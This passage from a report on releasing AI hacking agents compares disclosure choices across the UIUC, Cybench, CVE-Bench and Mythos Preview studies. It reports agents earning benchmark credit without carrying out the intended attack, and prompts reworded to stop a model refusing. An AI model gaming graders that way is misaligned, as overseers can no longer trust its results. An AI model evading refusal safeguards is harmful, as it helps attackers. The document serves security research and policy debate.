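Kang later made much the same criticism of the zero-day study. Kang (2025), in *CVE-Bench*, a conference talk, said he was "picking on my own lab" and asked whether AI could find 60% of exploits in the wild, as the earlier test might suggest. He was rounding up the preprint's 53%. This is the closest thing to a public reply from the authors. To reduce selection bias, the group had collected critical flaws in open-source web applications disclosed over about six weeks, but it had to discard roughly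 half of them, mostly because outsiders could not obtain the software. The success rate without descriptions was about 10% on the remaining 40.

No agent that Zhu and colleagues tested exploited more than a quarter of the 40 flaws, even with a description and a newer model, GPT-4o. This figure is not directly comparable with the 87% in the one-day study, because all 40 flaws were critical and the agents had to achieve one of eight set goals, such as logging in as an administrator. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that the 15 flaws in the one-day study were unusually easy to exploit.

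### Rohlf's case against secrecy

Besides doubting the results, Rohlf argued that releasing the research would not have put anyone at risk. He wrote that security researchers generally value open discussion and that secrecy only keeps information from defenders, who should assume attackers already have similar tools. He also worried that alarming claims without data would encourage the false belief that AI models were dangerous for cybersecurity and had to be controlled.

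Rohlf offered no evidence that attackers had AI hacking agents. Happe and colleagues found criminals selling language models for phishing and malware. They knew of no autonomous hacking tool for sale but expected one soon. Skilled attackers could have built their own privately, so this finding does not refute Rohlf's assumption, but makes it less certain than he suggests.

His claim about defenders is also hard to reconcile with his statement, in the same reply, that good defence never relies on knowing an attacker's exploit or tool. If so, most defenders lost little by not seeing the prompt, but they did lose the means to judge how worried to be. A company that believed GPT-4 could build exploits from short descriptions had more reason to speed up its patching than one that believed the model could only follow published instructions.

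Much of the material needed to decide between those beliefs was fairly harmless. The group could have released a list of the web pages the agent opened, the results for each flaw and the number of flaws tested with the scanners, without publishing the prompts that OpenAI had asked it to withhold.

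## How other researchers and AI companies decide what to release

Kang's group kept its hacking agents private, while most other academics who built similar agents in the same period published their code. As AI models improved, the more important decisions about access passed to the companies that develop them.

### A survey of 15 hacking prototypes

Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, examined how researchers who build AI hacking tools justify their work. They started from ten recent literature reviews, traced the references back to the two earliest prototypes, and used Google Scholar to find later papers that cited either one. They kept English-language papers on penetration testing, in which a tester, with the owner's permission, attacks a system to find its weaknesses. They ended up with 16 papers describing 15 prototypes.

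The papers on 13 of the prototypes mentioned ethics, and the developers of ten had released their code or other artifacts. Only one paper mentioned an ethics board. The most common justification, in 60% of the papers, was that defenders had to prepare for attackers with AI tools. In a fifth, the developers wrote that their prototype was not yet sophisticated enough for real use. Happe and Cito thought some of these reassurances were inconsistent with the results. One team reported that its system fully succeeded in five of ten simulated networks, then wrote in its ethics section that the system could do only limited harm because it had few capabilities.

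The survey's table sorts the papers by what their authors shared.

| Category | What the authors shared | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | Code and prompts | 10 |
| Prompts | Example prompts but no code | 3 |
| Upon request | An offer to share privately | 2 (the UIUC website and one-day studies) |
| None | Neither code nor prompts | 1 (the UIUC zero-day preprint) |

These rows add up to 16 papers, six of them without a full release, but the survey's text counts only five without one. The table also marks 14 papers as mentioning ethics, while the text counts 13. Happe and Cito probably counted the UIUC website and one-day agents as a single prototype, which would explain both differences. On either count, all three papers that published neither code nor prompts came from Kang's group.

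The survey probably overstates how open the field was. Happe and Cito wrote three of the ten fully released papers, and only seven of the other 13 were fully released. The two prototypes they started from, one of them their own, were both open, and researchers who cite open tools may be more likely to publish theirs.

Happe and Cito based the "upon request" label on the wording of the papers. They do not report asking for the prompts, so the survey does not show whether the group would have supplied them.

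### Disclosing a flaw and releasing a tool

The survey's main argument rests on the difference between an exploit for a particular flaw and a general tool. An exploit endangers everyone who has not patched the flaw, so ethical hackers usually follow coordinated disclosure. A tool such as sqlmap automates a technique that works wherever a certain kind of weakness exists, and the security industry routinely publishes such tools. Happe and Cito think the prompts and software around a language model are tools of this kind. They recommend that researchers report the flaws their agents find and treat the agents as publishable.

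By this standard, Kang's group was right not to name the vulnerable live website but did not need to withhold its prompts. Happe and Cito also question how the group got approval to test live sites. The question is fair, but it has little bearing on whether to publish the prompts.

There is a good case against treating agents like sqlmap. Someone using sqlmap has to recognise where it might work and know what to do with the result, whereas an agent makes many of those choices itself. Publishing an agent may therefore help an unskilled attacker more. Happe and Cito accept that autonomy increases the possible damage, but they would have a human approve dangerous actions. That would prevent accidents during legitimate testing, but a criminal could download the code and delete the approval step.

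Publication is also permanent, while researchers can release a withheld prompt later. This matters while models are improving, because someone can connect old agent code to a new model and get a much more capable attacker. But a better model also needs less help from the code, so withholding the code does less to prevent attacks.

The security industry sometimes vets the users of a general tool. Happe and Cito note that sellers of command-and-control software, which directs machines that a tester has already broken into, often check buyers' backgrounds. They cite Cobalt Strike and set such software apart because testers use it covertly and ransomware gangs could abuse it. Free equivalents are publicly available, so the checks offer limited protection. Still, vetting buyers is a closer precedent for release on request than coordinated disclosure is, and it involves more scrutiny than Kang's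 group described.

### Why the Cybench researchers published

A team at Stanford University faced the same choice in August 2024 and published its agent, code and data. The team's paper, *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024), tested eight models on 40 tasks from professional capture-the-flag competitions. Its ethics statement cites the UIUC papers as examples of the opposite choice.

Zhang and colleagues conceded that criminals might use their agent against real systems. They also thought that AI agents might soon greatly outperform conventional hacking tools, and that publishing their work could speed this up. But they argued that agents at the time could not complete difficult tasks. Without hints, no agent solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, and the hardest task had taken almost 25 hours. They compared their agent to Metasploit, which the industry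 accepts because it helps defenders so much. Because other researchers had already released similar agents, Zhang and colleagues expected theirs to add little risk.

The point about weak agents was true only for a while, and the release stayed public after agents improved. The argument from earlier releases has a different problem. If every team measures only the risk it adds to what is already public, each release can look harmless while the releases together make attacks much easier. That argument was stronger for Cybench than it would have been for the first team to publish.

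Zhang and colleagues also wanted to give policymakers evidence about what agents could do, and to let other scientists check and extend the work. They wrote that "obscurity can ensure irreproducibility", though they admitted that publishing code does not guarantee a reproducible result.

Kang's group later benefited from Cybench's openness. For its 2025 benchmark, CVE-Bench, it took the Cybench agent, rewrote the parts of the prompt about submitting answers, and ran the agent on 40 real website flaws. Given a description of each flaw and five attempts, the agent exploited one of the 40 (2.5%). The group could also see that the agent did badly because its design suited puzzles with a clear target, while the new tasks required a lot of exploration. Outsiders could not run a comparable test on the 2024 UIUC agents without getting the missing material from the group.

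### What Kang's group released later

Kang's group was much more open with CVE-Bench than with its agents. It published the vulnerable applications, the code that grades attacks and the instructions for each task. The paper prints three of these prompts in full. In their impact statement, the researchers note that the work relies on publicly available flaws and exploits, and encourage others to add more. Most of the flaws in the one-day study were also public, so public availability alone cannot explain the change.

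A more likely explanation is that the group released a different kind of prompt. The CVE-Bench prompts list an agent's target, its goals and the attacks it may not use, but contain little advice on how to hack. The paper also prints some of the wording the group gave two outside agents, but it describes only the structure of the group's own team of agents and the team's added access to sqlmap.

That team was not clearly the most dangerous of the three, because AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent that anyone could already download, had the best pass at 5 in the tests without descriptions of the flaws. Keeping the team's prompts private could do little to stop an attacker who had AutoGPT and the same model.

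The group also held back most of its reference exploits, the worked solutions that prove each flaw is exploitable. According to the project's public instructions, Kang's group offered them on request and published one example in July 2025. It does not plan to publish the rest because future models might learn the answers in training, which would make the benchmark useless. Researchers can therefore have good reasons for secrecy that are unrelated to crime, even when they think a release would be safe.

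Publishing the graders made the group's mistakes easier to discuss. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes two ways agents had passed tests without carrying out the intended attack. In three tasks, an agent that was supposed to make a website contact a forbidden server could get credit for contacting the server itself. In nine others, it could get credit for inserting a database command that never ran. Fixing the first problem lowered agents' success rates by up to 10 percentage points, and fixing the second lowered them by up to 32.5 points.

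The group found these problems itself, so the corrections can't be credited entirely to openness. But other researchers can see what changed and use the corrected version, as *CyberEvolver* (2026) did for its experiments. The fall in the zero-day study's score between 2024 and 2026 is much harder to interpret, because outsiders have neither the agents nor their logs.

The group's terms became stricter for the zero-day agents. In the March 2026 version, Zhu and colleagues write that OpenAI had asked them to keep the agents themselves confidential, whereas the April 2024 request covered only the prompts. The new ethics section also lacks the earlier offer to share material with people who ask.

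The European Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics still included the paper in its 2026 conference proceedings. The International Conference on Machine Learning had accepted CVE-Bench, with its public code, in 2025.

### What a withheld prompt protects in 2026

Models now supply far more of the skill than GPT-4 did. *CyberEvolver* lists a success rate on CVE-Bench of 10% in March 2025, for agents without descriptions of the flaws, and 90% in February 2026, for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the later test seems to have used only 34 of the 40 tasks, and it used the original version of the benchmark, which had grading errors. Those errors are too small to explain most of the increase.

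The number of new flaws found by AI has also grown quickly. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, AI found its first in 2024, and reported discoveries stayed in the single or double digits for most of 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500.

Anthropic tested a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, on one-day vulnerabilities, which Kang's group had studied in April 2024. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave the model 18 recent security patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. The model could compare the code before and after each patch, but it did not see the official advisory. It also had no internet access, so it could not look up a published exploit. Rohlf's main objection to the one-day study was that its agent could have done so.

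Mythos Preview first had to turn each patch into a crash, to show that it had located the flaw and could trigger it, and did so for 14 of the 18 patches. It then had to turn the crash into an exploit that could read a secret file that ordinary JavaScript can't access, and that worked only on the unpatched version. It succeeded for eight, completing the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The test used a stand-alone version of Firefox's JavaScript engine, so an attacker would still need to get through the browser's other defences, find victims and avoid detection.

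Six models took the same test with the same tools and information. One produced eight exploits, Claude Opus 4.8 produced two, two older models produced one each, and the other two produced none. The difference came from the choice of model. In the 2024 website study, by contrast, removing the documents and detailed prompt made GPT-4 perform about as badly as GPT-3.5.

Xiao and colleagues did not compare different prompts, so their results do not show that wording no longer matters. They also did a lot of preparation. For a second test, on 21 flaws in the core of Microsoft Windows, they gave Mythos Preview reconstructed source code, a list of the functions that each patch had changed, and a test machine that crashed whenever the model triggered a memory error. The model gained full control of the machine through eight of the flaws, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. An attacker might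 learn more from a well-built test environment like this than from a prompt's wording.

A prompt can still help by making a model less likely to refuse. The prompts in the UIUC zero-day study included statements intended to prevent refusals, and Zhu and colleagues reworded the opening for OpenAI's o3, which then refused only 2.9% of the time. Xiao and colleagues avoided refusals by turning off their models' safeguards, which an outside attacker cannot do. It is therefore reasonable for researchers not to publish the exact wording that defeats a current model's safeguards, and to send it to the model's developer, which can fix the weakness.

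The Firefox results also weaken a common reason for delaying technical details. As Happe and Cito explain, Google's Project Zero usually waits another 30 days after a vendor releases a fix, to give users time to install it. Mythos Preview did not need a researcher's write-up, because the patch contained enough information. Mozilla publishes its code changes before it ships them to users, and the median gap for the flaws in this test was 19 days. Faster patching would protect those users better than having researchers withhold details for longer.

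### Restricting the model

Anthropic responded to Mythos Preview's abilities by limiting who could use it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting programme, Project Glasswing, as an effort to secure the world's most critical software. It began in April 2026 with roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services (*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, 2026). Anthropic announced about 150 more in June, including power, water and healthcare organisations, according to a timeline on a personal website (*AI & Security*, 2026).

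Giving selected defenders the model first resembles the two tiers of access that Kang proposed in 2024. It restricts access to the model, which is now the most important part of the system, and gives those defenders a head start, which withholding a prompt did not do. But the company chooses the defenders. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may need the model as much as Microsoft does but be much less likely to get it.

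Restricted access also makes a company's safety claims harder to check. Xiao and colleagues describe their tests in detail, and researchers could build similar ones for models they can use. But they couldn't check the Mythos Preview results without Anthropic's permission to use the model. In 2024, anyone with an OpenAI account could at least try to rebuild the UIUC agent, as Rohlf did in a limited way.

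The protection is also temporary. Even with safeguards off, Anthropic's public models could build only a few of the Firefox exploits, but they were improving quickly. In the crash test, the number of patches they could use rose from two for Opus 4.5 to 11 for Opus 4.8. The value of a restricted release depends on how much patching happens before similar models become widely available.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

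Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They say there is no immediate threat to the public.

*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods. They are also restricting access to the research, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026).

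This is closer to coordinated disclosure than the UIUC case was, because defenders have something specific to do. The statement urges a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies say these standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the older methods' weaknesses. They plan to move their own systems by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. But no single vendor can fix the problem with a patch. Every organisation that uses the older methods has to replace them, and will remain exposed until it does.

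Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research down. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a pause would mainly give defenders less warning. Her position is compatible with withholding an attack for a while, since researchers can keep looking for weaknesses in the meantime.

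A long silence would be harder to reconcile with how cryptographers work. They trust a system after many independent experts have tried and failed to break it, as the joint statement acknowledges. Without seeing the new methods, experts cannot test them on the replacement standards or judge which older systems need replacing first. For now, they have to rely on the companies' assurance that the new standards are safe from these attacks.
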